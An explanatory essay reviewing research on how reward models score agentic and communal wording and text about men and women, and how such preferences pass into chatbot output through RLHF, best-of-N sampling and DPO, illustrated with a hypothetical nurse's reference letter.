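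When the question asked for the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than Gemma-based models did. The differences had a Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43, so the group averages were about 0.4 standard deviations apart. If the results in each group follow a bell curve, the two groups overlap heavily. A random result from a Llama-based model would favor agency more than a random result from a Gemma-based model about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups did not differ.

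The pattern reversed when the question was about the worst thing. Llama-based models ranked communion words higher than Gemma-based models did, and agency words lower.

This reversal helps rule out the possibility that Llama-based models favor agency words just because those words are more common or easier to recognize. In 2025 the team had found that most of the ten models give higher scores to common English words, whether the question is about the best thing or the worst. If that explained the preference for agency words, the Llama-based models should favor them for both kinds of question. Instead, the ranking depends on whether the answer is supposed to be good or bad, as it would if the models treated agency and communion as values.

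The reversal also means that the score a reward model gives "success" depends on the question. A reference letter calls for praise, so it is closer to the positive questions than to the negative ones, but this is only an analogy.

Both Gemma-based and Llama-based reward models favor communal words, and Llama-based models prefer agentic words only relative to Gemma-based ones. Among each model's ten highest-scoring tokens, Gemma-based models had an average of 5 communal words and no agentic words, while Llama-based models had 3.67 communal words and 2.33 agentic words. In the Llama-based models' top ten, communal words also ranked higher, with an average rank of 3.75 compared with 6.67 for agentic words.

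Christian and colleagues repeated the analysis with a dictionary of moral vocabulary. For positive questions, Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher, and Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. The care result fits the communion result, and it also reversed for negative questions. The authority, loyalty and sanctity results didn't reverse, so they are harder to interpret as differences in what the models treat as good.

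The set of models has two weaknesses. Three of the four Gemma-based models have 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), while the Llama-based models have between 3 and 8 billion, so a difference between the groups could partly reflect size. Two of the four Gemma-based models are also versions of the same product by the developer Skywork. The researchers dealt with both problems by examining the base models and then training their own reward models.

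### Tracing the difference to the base models

If reward models get this preference from their base models, it should be visible before any reward training. A base model has no reward scores, but it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The researchers therefore asked Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B the same 54 questions and ranked 82 nouns from the Big Two dictionary by the probability each model assigned to them as answers.

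The pattern was the same in the instruction-tuned versions, which the companies have trained to answer users, and in the pretrained versions, which have only learned to predict text. For positive questions, Llama ranked agency nouns higher and Gemma ranked communion nouns higher, and for negative questions this reversed. The difference must therefore begin before the companies train the models to act as assistants. The study doesn't identify which features of the training text cause it.

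The researchers then compared the two base models in a more general way, without a word list. The formula that links reward scores to a writing model's probabilities also works in reverse: given the probabilities before and after training, one can calculate what reward would have produced the change. It's possible to do the same calculation with two models that have no such history. Treat Gemma as the "before" model and Llama as the "after" model, and ask what reward would turn one into the other. If p is the probability that Gemma gives a token and q is the probability that Llama gives it, this implicit reward depends on

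log q − log p

A positive value means that Llama is more likely than Gemma to give that answer.

The trouble with this formula is that it exaggerates differences between answers that neither model would ever give. Suppose Gemma gives "Freedom" a probability of 5% and Llama gives it 50%. The difference in logs is about 2.3. Now suppose that Gemma gives some fragment of computer code a probability of one in a trillion and Llama gives it one in a billion. The difference is about 6.9, three times as large, although no user would see that fragment from either model. Christian and colleagues therefore multiply by the average probability:

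score = ½(p + q) × (log q − log p)

"Freedom" now gets about 0.63 and the fragment gets almost exactly zero.

To check that the score detects real differences in values, the researchers trained a copy of Gemma to answer positive questions with one of ten words about authority, such as "obedience" and "hierarchy". They then compared the copy with the original. Those ten words had the ten highest scores, and words from the other moral categories scored zero.

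For the question about the greatest thing ever, the comparison between Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B ranked 85,517 tokens. "Freedom" came first with a score of 0.50, and "Love" came second to last with −0.39, just above the pair of asterisks that marks bold text. It's striking that these two words ended up at opposite ends, because the method used no word list to look for agency or communion. The rest of the ranking is less clearly divided. For example, "Friend", presumably the start of "friendship" in many answers, was sixth on Llama's side.

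The researchers repeated this comparison for every pairing of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 models and the Llama 3 models with up to 70 billion parameters. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings, and the gap usually grew with model size. Size is therefore unlikely to explain the difference between the ten reward models. These results are strong evidence about two words and one question, but the broader claim about agency and communion depends more on the tests with full word lists.

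### How much preference data it takes to close the gap

The best evidence that the base model causes the difference comes from two reward models that Christian and colleagues trained on the same preference pairs with the same settings. One was based on Llama 3.2 3B and the other on Gemma 2 2B, so any difference between them has to come from the base models.

Their main run used about 77,000 preference pairs. They saved a copy of each model every 1,000 training steps and searched the full vocabulary each time to track how the preference changed. The gap was widest at the start. It narrowed over the first four copies, but stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training and never closed.

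As the gap narrowed, each model's rankings moved toward the other's. The Gemma-based model came to rank agency words like "choice" higher and communion words like "neighbors" and "volunteers" lower. The Llama-based model came to rank "marriages" and "families" higher and "accuracy" and "decision" lower.

The top words are a poor guide to these averages. At the end of the run, the Llama-based model's five highest tokens included "LOVE", ".SUCCESS" and "groot". The Gemma-based model's five were versions of "wonder" and "sonder", plus "Possibility". A reader who saw only these lists could easily conclude that the Llama-based model was more communal.

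The researchers next varied the amount of data, using 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 or 106,000 pairs from a different collection. The source of the pairs made little difference, but the gap between Llama and Gemma shrank as the number of pairs grew. It took roughly 100,000 pairs to remove most of the gap.

If the gap between the two models closes, they rank agentic and communal words similarly, but both could still favor communal words. For someone who wants to know how a chatbot will describe Anna, a preference the models share matters as much as a difference between them.

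Two other results suggest that training on 100,000 pairs does not always close the gap between reward models. In one, the researchers repeated the training with a third base model, Qwen2.5 3B. The resulting reward model favored communion even more than the Gemma-based one. Its gap with the other models did not narrow during the main run and may have widened, and the gap remained in the run with 106,000 pairs.

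The other result comes from two outside reward models, one based on Llama and one on Gemma, trained on more than 630,000 preference pairs. The gap between them was still large. However, their developers used a method designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text, which may also have preserved its preferences. Two models trained the same way aren't enough to separate the effect of the method from the effect of the data.

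The team's own method may have had a similar effect. To save computing power, they trained a small set of added parameters and left the original ones unchanged. Training all the parameters might erase the base model's preferences sooner, but the study didn't compare the two methods.

Research on a different trait also points to the influence of the base model. In *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used a cognitive science model of polite speech to measure how language models balance competing goals, such as being informative and being kind. They followed open models through reward training and found that values shifted most early on, and that the choice of base model and pretraining data had a more lasting effect than the choice of feedback data or training method.

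*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and Kamath, 2025) held the preference data constant and found that different training algorithms gave chatbots different values. A developer who switches from Gemma to Llama may therefore change a chatbot's wording by less or more than these reward scores suggest.

Some newer reward models were trained on far more data than the models in these experiments. A comparison in *Patterning in Practice* (2026) includes eight models from Skywork's second series, based on Llama and Qwen3. One of the eight learned from 40 million preference pairs, almost 400 times the largest amount in the controlled runs. The comparison measures how accurately models pick the better response, not whether they favor agentic or communal words. The gap may have vanished in these newer models, but the existing experiments can't show whether it has.

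### From "freedom" to a reference letter

The 54 questions all ask, in different words, for the best or worst thing there is. "Freedom" is a good answer because people value it, whereas words like "assertive" or "led" in a reference describe a person. The Big Two dictionary puts abstract values and personal traits in the same category, but a reward model could score "freedom" highly as a value and still score "assertive" low as a description of a nurse.

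Length is another obstacle. Christian and colleagues' 2025 study also searched for high-scoring answers of several tokens and found the same general patterns as with single tokens. But the patterns it describes for longer answers concern things like computer code, emoji and noncommittal replies, not agency and communion. Many of the best-scoring answers were also ungrammatical, so they have little in common with a letter.

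In a full letter, many other features affect the score. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five high-quality reward models and found persistent biases related to length, flattery, overconfidence and the styles of particular language models. These biases could easily outweigh the difference between "led" and "supported". Reward models are also less reliable on long texts, according to *Long-form RewardBench* (2026).

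The closest test with whole responses had different results. For *EVALUESTEER*, Ghate, Liu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o answer 24 questions about values and rewrite the answers in 16 styles, which varied in warmth, confidence, length and reading difficulty. They checked which styles six models preferred when the models had no information about the user. Four were general chatbots acting as judges, and two were Skywork reward models, one based on Llama and one on Qwen3.

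All six models leaned toward the colder, more formal style, and for some the preference was statistically significant. The paper is inconsistent about which models preferred confident wording. It reports this preference for GPT-4.1 Mini alone in one passage and for five of the six models in another.

The Qwen3 result contrasts with the token search, where the Qwen-based model favored communal words. The two models differ in version and training data, so the results don't contradict each other, but they suggest that a model that ranks "love" highly doesn't necessarily give warm prose a high score. "Warm" in this test also refers to how the chatbot addresses the user, and a letter can call Anna compassionate in a formal tone.

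Preference data can instead favor warmth. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) found that the labels in MultiPref, a public collection of preference pairs, mildly favor politer, friendlier and more empathetic replies, though they favor longer replies much more strongly. Whether a reward model favors warmth may therefore depend on the data as well as the base model, and on what kind of warmth the researchers measure.

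A simple, more direct test would pair a request for a nurse's reference with two letters that differ only in whether Anna "led" or "supported" the switch to new software, then compare the scores from reward models with different base models. None of the studies above did this. Even a clear preference for "led" would leave open whether a male nurse gets the same bonus. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) is closer to that separate question, since it tested how reward models score text that mentions gender.

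## Whether reward models score text about men and women differently

A reward model that favors agentic wording could favor it equally for everyone, or more when the subject is a man. The tests by Christian and colleagues can't distinguish these possibilities, because the one-word answers they use don't describe anyone. In tests that mention gender, most reward models have preferred sentences that fit gender stereotypes. Models differ in whether they score men or women higher overall.

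Suppose a male nurse called Mark has the same record as Anna, whose "led" sentence scored 0.8 points higher than her "supported" sentence in the earlier example. If Mark's "led" sentence also scores 0.8 points higher, the reward preference is uniform. If his scores 0.8 points higher but hers scores only 0.3 higher, the preference is gender-dependent. In the second case, if the writing model starts out choosing "led" 40% of the time for both of them and β is 1, after training it will choose "led" about 60% of the time for Mark and about 47% for Anna, although the reward model prefers "led" for both.

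A third possibility is that the reward model might score every text about Mark 0.5 points higher than the same text about Anna. This would not affect training on reference letters. The request already names the person, so training compares Mark's drafts with each other and Anna's drafts with each other, and the extra 0.5 cancels out. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (Demir, Shen and colleagues, 2026) explains this for GRPO, a training algorithm that judges each response against others written for the same prompt. A flat bonus for men would matter when the request leaves gender open ("write a story about a nurse") or when someone uses the scores to rank texts about different people. Anna's gender would affect her letter if it changed which of her drafts scored highest.

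### Turning bias tests into preference pairs

Ghazaryan and Dönmez ran the broadest test of gender in reward models so far, scoring text with 27 models. Sixteen were dedicated reward models, and the other 11 were chatbots tuned directly on preference pairs. These chatbots have no separate reward model, so the researchers used an implicit reward, calculated from how much tuning changed the probability the chatbot gives a text. They studied five of the dedicated models closely, all of which do well on RewardBench.

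They took existing tests of social bias and rewrote them as pairs of responses to one prompt. Two of the tests cover gender.

Each StereoSet item has a sentence about a member of some group and three continuations: one that fits a stereotype, one that contradicts it and one that is irrelevant. To take an invented example, "My sister started a new job" could be followed by "She is kind to everyone there", which fits the stereotype, or "She is already running the place", which contradicts it. The reward model scores both of these continuations, and the researchers record which scores higher. StereoSet has 242 such pairs about gender.

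WinoGender has 240 pairs of sentences that differ only in whether the pronoun is male or female, covering 60 occupations. For example, the prompt might be "The technician told the customer that", and the two responses "he could pay with cash" and "she could pay with cash".

StereoSet is closer to Anna's situation because it fixes the person's gender and varies the description. WinoGender mostly measures the flat bonus that cancels out during training when the request names the person.

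Because reward models use different scales, Ghazaryan and Dönmez report the results as log-odds. If the female version wins in a share p of the pairs, then

log-odds = log(p / (1 − p))

A value of 0 means an even split, and a negative value means that the male version wins more often. The reward model Skywork-8B scored −1.012 on WinoGender. To convert this back, calculate

p = 1 / (1 + e^(1.012)) ≈ 0.27

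The female version won 64 of the 240 pairs and the male version won 176. This count ignores the size of each win, so a model that always preferred "he" by a tiny margin would look extremely biased.

### Most models prefer the stereotype

On StereoSet, 12 of the 16 dedicated reward models significantly preferred the gender stereotype, and none significantly preferred the opposite. On WinoGender, the models were split, with six leaning male, four leaning female and six showing no clear preference.

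The results below, converted from log-odds to percentages, are for the five models that the researchers studied closely. WinoGender appears twice because the researchers repeated it with an explicit instruction to complete the sentence.

| Reward model | Base model | Stereotype wins (StereoSet, gender) | Female version wins (WinoGender) | Female version wins, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
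| Skywork-8B | Llama | 64% | 27% | 39% |
| ArmoRM-8B | Llama | 67% | 51% | 41% |
| INF-ORM-70B | Llama | 63% | 47% | 53% |
| InternLM2-7B | InternLM2 | 52% | 60% | 64% |
| Eurus-RM-7B | Mistral | 64% | 65% | 70% |

ArmoRM shows most clearly why one test is not enough. It preferred the male and female versions of the WinoGender pairs almost equally often, but it preferred the gender stereotype on StereoSet more often than any of the other four models. Eurus preferred the female version in most WinoGender pairs but also preferred the stereotype on StereoSet. Across the 16 dedicated models, the size of a model's bias on one test did not significantly predict the size of its bias on the other.

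This makes sense if the two tests measure different things. A reward model can give the same score to "he" and "she" in a sentence about paying with cash and still score text higher when it describes a sister as kind. A developer who checked only for the flat bonus would pass ArmoRM and miss a preference that could change Anna's letter.

The base model doesn't determine which gender a reward model favors either. Skywork-8B and ArmoRM are both based on Llama, but the female version scored higher in 27% of the WinoGender pairs with one and 51% with the other. Llama-based models rank agentic words higher than Gemma-based ones do, but a developer can't tell from this whether a particular model favors men.

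An overall bias score can also hide gender bias. Skywork-8B's overall StereoSet score is almost neutral because the model avoids stereotypes about race and religion but prefers those about gender and occupations, and the two nearly cancel out. Ghazaryan and Dönmez suggest that current preference data reduces racial and religious stereotypes but not gender ones.

Across the 24 models with a published RewardBench score, rank had almost no correlation with the size of the WinoGender bias (−0.09). Higher-ranked models did avoid racial and religious stereotypes more. Gender stereotyping increased slightly with rank, but this trend came from the directly tuned chatbots, which rank lower and stay close to neutral. Among dedicated reward models, rank and gender stereotyping were unrelated. All eight models with RewardBench scores above 84 leaned toward the gender stereotype, including OffsetBias-8B,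 whose developers trained it on data meant to remove biases.

### How much the results depend on the prompt

Reward models normally score answers to requests, but these tests contain only a piece of text and its continuation. Adding "Complete the following sentence" to the WinoGender prompts changed which version scored higher in 9% to 32% of the pairs, depending on the model. Skywork-8B's preference for male versions shrank by more than half. ArmoRM had split evenly without the instruction but leaned toward the male versions with it, so its balanced result also depends on the prompt.

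Some of the WinoGender differences are noise. When the researchers rescored the same text, changing only how many items the computer processed at once, the higher-scoring version changed in 2% to 20% of comparisons. ArmoRM was one of the least stable models because its scores for "he" and "she" differ by about as much as the rounding errors. The researchers warn against interpreting small WinoGender differences.

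The StereoSet results are more robust. Rescoring identical text changed at most 4.3% of the winners. An explicit instruction changed 13% to 23%, but every clear preference on gender stayed in the same direction.

StereoSet doesn't show that reward models favor communal words for women. Many of its stereotypes have nothing to do with agency or communion. It also never tests the same pair of continuations with the gender swapped. A reward model that prefers "She is kind to everyone there" about a sister might also prefer "He is kind to everyone there" about a brother, which would be a uniform preference for kindness. The model may also score stereotypical sentences higher because stereotypes are familiar ideas and therefore seem more plausible.

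Two smaller studies also found stereotypes in reward scores. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) tested seven older reward models on StereoSet and on BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about social groups. The models showed stereotypes, but not consistently the same ones. In *Towards Reward Fairness in RLHF*, Ouyang, Hu and colleagues (2025) found that a standard reward model tended to give higher scores to the more stereotypical sentence in a data set covering nine kinds of bias, including gender. This was a brief check in a paper about spreading rewards evenly over different kinds of data, such as long and short responses, which is what "fairness" means in its title.

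### When the speaker or the user has a gender

Kumar, He and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, varied the speaker's stated gender by putting "I am a woman." or "I am a man." in front of identical responses. They trained their own reward models, many on Reddit replies to requests for advice, using upvotes as the measure of which reply readers preferred.

A reward model built from Llama 2 and trained on a legal advice forum scored identical comments differently when added sentences attributed one to a man and the other to a woman. It scored the woman's version higher about 90% of the time. The attribution also sometimes outweighed quality. Without the added sentences, the model gave the higher score to the comment that readers preferred 79% of the time. That rate fell by 9 points when the better comment came from "a man" and the worse one from "a woman",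 and rose by 6 points when the attributions were reversed.

Models trained on four Reddit forums all favored the added sentence "I am a woman." Models trained on preference data from Anthropic, in which machines wrote the responses, preferred no added sentence and favored women over men only slightly, if at all. The base models had different preferences before training, but these converged after training on the Reddit data. Kumar and colleagues conclude that the bias comes mainly from the preference data.

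That seems to conflict with Christian and colleagues' finding that the base model shapes the preference for agentic or communal words, but the two teams measured different preferences. The Reddit data may also just contain a strong signal about people who state their identity. A developer therefore can't assume that a gender preference and a vocabulary preference have the same source.

The Reddit result doesn't show that Anna would benefit, because the woman in that test is giving advice, whereas Anna is being described. A reward model could score advice from women highly and still give higher scores to letters that describe women as supportive.

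Demir and colleagues instead changed the race or gender mentioned in the prompt. They found that a Skywork reward model gives the same response a higher score when the prompt mentions a man. A bonus that was the same for every response would not affect training, but this one was larger for responses that the writing model had originally produced for the male prompts. This suggests that gender also changes how the reward model ranks responses, which does affect training. Demir and colleagues didn't check whether those responses were more agentic, so the link to wording remains a guess.

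*Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All* (Song, Yao and colleagues, 2025) compares reward model scores across academic fields, which it treats as social groups, but does not examine gender. Eight reward models each scored 2,000 research abstracts from each of eight fields, and all eight gave some fields significantly higher scores than others. The two models with the highest benchmark ranks had the smallest gaps, which appears to contradict Ghazaryan and Dönmez. However, Song and colleagues divide each gap by the model's average score, so adding 5 to every score would change the result without changing any preference. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that better models are fairer.

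Chat models can also act as judges, and their labels are sometimes used as preference data. *Language Models Show a 'Women-Are-Wonderful' Effect in Blame Attribution* (Sharma, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2026) tested four language models as judges of 11,270 personal conflicts from Reddit. Gender changed only a minority of verdicts, but those changes consistently favored women. These verdicts don't show which words the models would prefer in a letter about a woman.

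### Image reward models

Companies also train image generators with reward models, which score how well a picture fits a description and how much people will probably like it. *Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested several widely used reward models on sets of pictures that differ mainly in the race or gender of the person shown.

When the description named an occupation, the models tended to score a picture of a man higher for jobs that mostly men do in the United States, and a picture of a woman higher for jobs that mostly women do. But they also scored the man higher for a substantial number of jobs that mostly women do, and the reverse did not happen for jobs that mostly men do.

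The researchers also used descriptions about warmth, competence and agency, the closest thing to a test of agentic and communal wording with images. Descriptions of occupations produced much larger gender differences than these did. On average, about 27 of the 30 descriptions with the largest gaps named an occupation. If text reward models work the same way, the word "nurse" in Anna's letter might matter more than "led" or "supported". Whether they do is very uncertain, because a picture always shows a face, while a letter may indicate gender only through a name and a few pronouns.

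Reward models can also affect how images depict women and men. When Abdel Magid and colleagues used a reward model called PickScore to improve images, a filter flagged more of them as sexual, although no one had asked for sexual content. The flagged share rose by an average of 19 percentage points for images of women and 7 points for images of men.

*From Preferences to Prejudice* (Cai, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) traced gender preferences through the whole training process for a video generator. The preferences appeared in two collections of human choices between images, in the reward models trained on those choices, and in the videos the generator made after training with those models. The study measured who appears in a video rather than how text describes people, and a similar end-to-end study is missing for letters.

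### The missing two-by-two test

Comparing an agentic and a communal letter about Anna would not be enough. A direct test also needs the same two letters about a man. Give all four to a reward model, each with a request that names the right person, and calculate

gender-dependent preference = [r(man, agentic) − r(man, communal)] − [r(woman, agentic) − r(woman, communal)]

For Mark and Anna, this is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. A general preference for agentic words appears in both brackets, so the subtraction removes it. A general preference for letters about men cancels within each bracket, because each bracket compares two letters about the same person. A result near zero would mean the preference for agentic words is about the same for men and women.

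Existing studies suggest several precautions. The versions about a man and a woman should have the same length and describe the same achievements. The test needs many letters and names, since a name can also suggest age or race. Researchers should score identical text more than once to measure the noise, and word the request in more than one way. It would also help to test words for competence, such as "capable", separately from words for assertiveness, such as "forceful".

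Nobody appears to have published this test with a reward model, although most of the materials exist. Wan and Chang have agentic and communal versions of the same biography sentences, and Demir and colleagues wrote rules that swap gendered words and fix the grammar.

In the nearest published experiment, *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026) asked six chat models to act as recruiters and rate from 1 to 10 how strongly they would recommend a job to a candidate. Half of the 40 job ads used agentic language and half used communal language. The candidates had identical qualifications, and only their stated gender varied.

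| Candidate | Agentic ads | Communal ads | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | 6.72 | 7.53 | 0.82 |
| Man | 6.85 | 7.11 | 0.26 |

(The differences come from unrounded averages.)

Most of this pattern is a bonus for women in communal jobs, rather than the penalty for agentic language that Kitahara and Yamaguchi describe. Women scored 0.42 points higher than men for the communal ads and only 0.13 points lower for the agentic ones. The researchers also tested women and men separately, and found a significant difference between the two kinds of ad only for women. That doesn't establish that women and men differ, which would require a direct test of the gap between ads for women (0.82 points) against the gap for men (0.26).

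The ads also described different jobs, with titles like "Senior Sales Strategist" for the agentic ones and "Patient Care Coordinator" for the communal ones. Hiding the titles left most of the effect in place (0.69 points for women and 0.28 for men), but the descriptions still showed what kind of work it was. The chat models may have been steering women toward caring work, regardless of whether the ads used words like "supportive".

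## How a reward preference enters the text a model writes

If a reward model scores "led" above "supported", whether Anna's letter changes depends on how training uses that score. The formula for the goal of standard reward training implies that even a preference that is the same for everyone can widen or narrow the gap between letters about men and letters about women.

### From scores to odds

Reward training has two aims that conflict. The writing model should earn high scores, but it should also stay close to how it wrote before, because a model trained only for high scores can drift into odd text that happens to score well. Christian and colleagues combine the aims by having training maximize

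average reward − (1/β) × drift

Drift is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities differs from another. It is zero if training has changed nothing. A larger β lowers the penalty on drift, so the reward has more influence.

The best trade-off is easy to find when there are only two possible sentences. Let p be the probability that the writing model chooses "led", and let d be the difference between the two scores. Raising p slightly adds reward at the rate d. It also adds drift, at a rate equal to the distance that the log-odds of "led", log(p / (1 − p)), have already moved. Gain and cost balance when

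log-odds after = log-odds before + β × d

which is the same as

odds after = odds before × e^(β × d)

Anna's "led" sentence scored 0.8 points higher than the alternative, so with β at 1, training multiplies its odds by e^0.8, or 2.23, which raises its probability from 40% to 60%, as found earlier.

If the reward model adds the same bonus for each agentic sentence in a letter, and the writing model generates each sentence independently, the bonus multiplies the odds that a sentence is agentic by the same factor, whatever those odds were to begin with.

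*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows that without the drift penalty, the ideal result of training is a model that always gives the highest-scoring answer, even if labelers prefer that answer by only 51% to 49%. In that paper, β multiplies the penalty instead of the reward, so it equals 1 divided by the β used here. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, used a penalty weight of 0.1 in some of their training, equivalent to a β of 10 in the formula above.

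At that setting, a score difference of 0.11 triples the odds. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, labelers would pick the agentic version 52.7% of the time given that difference. A preference too slight for most people to notice could therefore have a large effect on the text. The effect is smaller if developers stop training before it reaches the optimum.

### When everyone gets the same bonus

Suppose that 60% of the sentences a model initially writes in letters about men are agentic, compared with 50% in letters about women, an agency gap of 10 points. A uniform reward preference then triples the odds of an agentic sentence in both sets of letters.

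- For men, 60% means odds of 1.5 to 1. Tripling gives 4.5 to 1, or 81.8%.
- For women, 50% means odds of 1 to 1. Tripling gives 3 to 1, or 75%.

The gap falls to 6.8 points, although the reward model treats men and women exactly alike. With lower starting shares, the same tripling widens the gap:

| Change in the odds of an agentic sentence | Men | Women | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
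| Tripled for everyone | 60% → 81.8% | 50% → 75% | 10 → 6.8 | 0.41 → 0.41 |
| Tripled for everyone, lower start | 20% → 42.9% | 10% → 25% | 10 → 17.9 | 0.81 → 0.81 |
| Cut to a third for everyone | 60% → 33.3% | 50% → 25% | 10 → 8.3 | 0.41 → 0.41 |
| Tripled for men, raised by half for women | 60% → 81.8% | 50% → 60% | 10 → 21.8 | 0.41 → 1.10 |

The third row shows a uniform preference for communal wording. This preference also narrows the gap, even though it pushes the text in the opposite direction from the one in the first row.

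In the first three rows, training adds the same amount to the log-odds for men and women, so the gap in log-odds stays the same. The gap in percentage points changes because a given step in log-odds moves a share near 50% much more than a share near 0% or 100%. For any fixed gap in log-odds, the gap in points is widest when the two shares are equally far above and below 50%. Shares of 60% and 50% are close to that position, so a uniform preference can widen their gap to at most 10.1 points, and almost any strong preference narrows it. Shares of 20% and 10% are further from that position and could end up as much as 20 points apart.

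Before-and-after comparisons of the agency gap are easy to misread. A smaller gap after training doesn't show that training reduced a bias, and a larger one doesn't show that the reward model favors men. Researchers should compare the log-odds as well.

A uniform preference can also change a gender gap only if the text already has one. In *Contaminated Collaboration*, a language model given a neutral prompt wrote essays with 61.0% agentic sentences about men and 59.1% about women. Tripling the odds of an agentic sentence would raise these to 82.4% and 81.3%. The essays would become much more agentic, but the gap would only shrink from 1.9 points to 1.2.

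A neutral reward model wouldn't remove an existing gap either. If it scores "led" and "supported" equally, the odds don't change, and the letters stay at 60% and 50%. Xiao and colleagues argue more generally that the starting model's biases persist through training even when the reward model represents human preferences perfectly. The effect is strongest at the extremes. If the writing model uses "led" about women 1% of the time, tripling the odds raises this only to 2.9%. If it never uses "led", no reward will make it start, a limiting case that Xiao and colleagues call "preference collapse".

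Two small language models showed signs of preference collapse. For two sampled answers to the same prompt, the starting model often gave one answer nearly all of the pair's combined probability, while the reward model's preferences were more even. The suspected cause is length, since longer answers have lower probabilities. Anna's two sentences are about equally long, so the problem may be much milder for them.

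The base model can therefore affect a letter twice, by influencing the reward model's scores and by supplying the writing model's starting probabilities. Christian and colleagues point out that correcting for the starting probabilities would solve only half of the problem.

### When the bonus depends on gender

In the last row of the table, the reward model gives agentic sentences a larger bonus in letters about men. This is the only row where the gap in log-odds changes, rising from 0.41 to 1.10. The gap in points more than doubles.

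Women's letters still become more agentic, from 50% to 60%, but an employer who compares Anna with Mark would find her letter further behind his than before training. Someone who looked only at letters about women would miss this and conclude that training had helped them.

With β at 1, the bonuses behind this row are 1.10 for men and 0.41 for women. The difference, 0.69, equals the increase in the log-odds gap and is also what the two-by-two test in the previous section would measure. If the formula holds, researchers could estimate a gender-dependent preference either by scoring four letters or by comparing a chatbot's letters before and after training.

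In *Contaminated Collaboration*, a gender-biased prompt lowered the agentic share in the model's essays about women from 59.1% to 28.8%, while the share for men barely changed. The prompt cut the odds of agentic language in essays about women by 72%, a larger drop than the fall to a third in the table. A user's instructions can therefore matter as much as a fairly strong reward preference.

Real training is more complicated than these examples. A sentence can be both agentic and communal, or neither. Reward models score the whole letter, so a fourth sentence about leadership may raise the score less than the first, or even lower it by sounding boastful. Agentic wording may also come with other features that affect the score, such as confidence or length. The examples are more useful for working out the direction of an effect than its size, which depends on details that developers rarely publish.

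### Choosing among drafts

Best-of-N sampling generates N drafts and keeps the one the reward model scores highest, without further training. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) describes how generating more drafts raises the reward but moves the text further from what the original model would write.

Suppose the reward model always scores "led" above "supported", and nothing else differs between drafts. Anna's letter will then say "led" if at least one draft does. If each draft says "led" 40% of the time, the chance with four drafts is

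1 − 0.6⁴ ≈ 87%

The draft with the highest score is selected whether it leads by 0.01 points or by 1 point. Other differences between the drafts also affect their scores, so a tiny preference for agentic or communal language would change the selection only when the scores are otherwise close.

Best-of-N also breaks the rule about log-odds. If the starting shares are 60% for men and 50% for women, and the reward model chooses between two drafts of each sentence, the shares become 84% and 75%. The gap shrinks from 10 points to 9, but the gap in log-odds grows from 0.41 to 0.56, even though the preference is uniform. With four drafts, the gap is only 3.7 points, but 0.93 in log-odds. A changed gap in log-odds is therefore evidence of a gender-dependent preference only if the developer used the kind of training the formula applies to.

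*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) proves that ordinary best-of-N can't match the formula in general. It proposes a softer version that picks a draft at random, giving higher-scoring drafts better odds. As the number of drafts grows, this version's results approach those of the formula.

### Training directly on preference pairs

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, skips the reward model. Developers train the writing model itself on preference pairs, and its own change in probabilities takes the place of a score:

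implicit reward = (1/β) × log(new probability / old probability)

An answer has a positive implicit reward if training has made it more likely. Training puts the implicit rewards of the two answers into the Bradley-Terry formula and adjusts the writing model until the formula's predictions match the labelers' choices.

Suppose labelers pick "led" over "supported" 69% of the time. In DPO, the implicit rewards for the two words then have to differ by 0.8. With β at 1, this difference multiplies the odds of "led" by 2.23 and raises its probability from 40% to 60%, just as training with a separate reward model does. The two methods have the same ideal result but can differ in practice, because DPO usually learns from a fixed set of answers, whereas training with a reward model scores new answers as the model changes.

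With DPO, the writing model can learn a gender-dependent preference directly from the labels. If labelers choose "led" more often in pairs about men than in pairs about women, the model learns to favor the word more strongly when writing about men. Some developers also have a reward model label the pairs, so the writing model learns the reward model's preferences.

### What preference training does to real text

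No study has isolated an agentic or communal reward preference, trained a writing model with it, and then compared the model's text about men and women. Christian and colleagues infer an effect on chatbots from the words their reward models score highest. Ghazaryan and Dönmez, who found gender stereotypes in reward scores, acknowledge that they didn't test whether these stereotypes reach a trained model. The existing evidence is about other features of text or other kinds of bias.

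Zhang and colleagues ran the clearest experiment on how a preference spreads, using bold text and lists. They first removed answers with these features from a set of preference pairs. A reward model trained on the remaining pairs preferred a response with a list to the same response without one 51% of the time. Adding pairs that favored lists, equal to 0.7% of the data, raised this to 77.5%. The same amount of data favoring bold text raised the preference for bold text from 57.5% to 88%.

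They then used four of their reward models to train copies of a Llama chatbot with DPO. All four copies used more bold text and lists after training. List use increased even with the reward model that was almost neutral about lists, perhaps because it rewarded longer or more thorough answers, which tend to contain them. If agentic words work the same way, a chatbot could start writing "led" more often even if its reward model shows almost no preference for the word when tested directly.

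However, a preference doesn't always affect the text a model writes. Sample answers in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) became longer and gained bold text after DPO with an uncorrected reward model. But in *BA-DPO* (2026), DPO on a public set of human preferences barely changed how often a model used formatting. For the larger model tested, the rate rose from 56.0% to 56.7%, which is within the noise between training runs.

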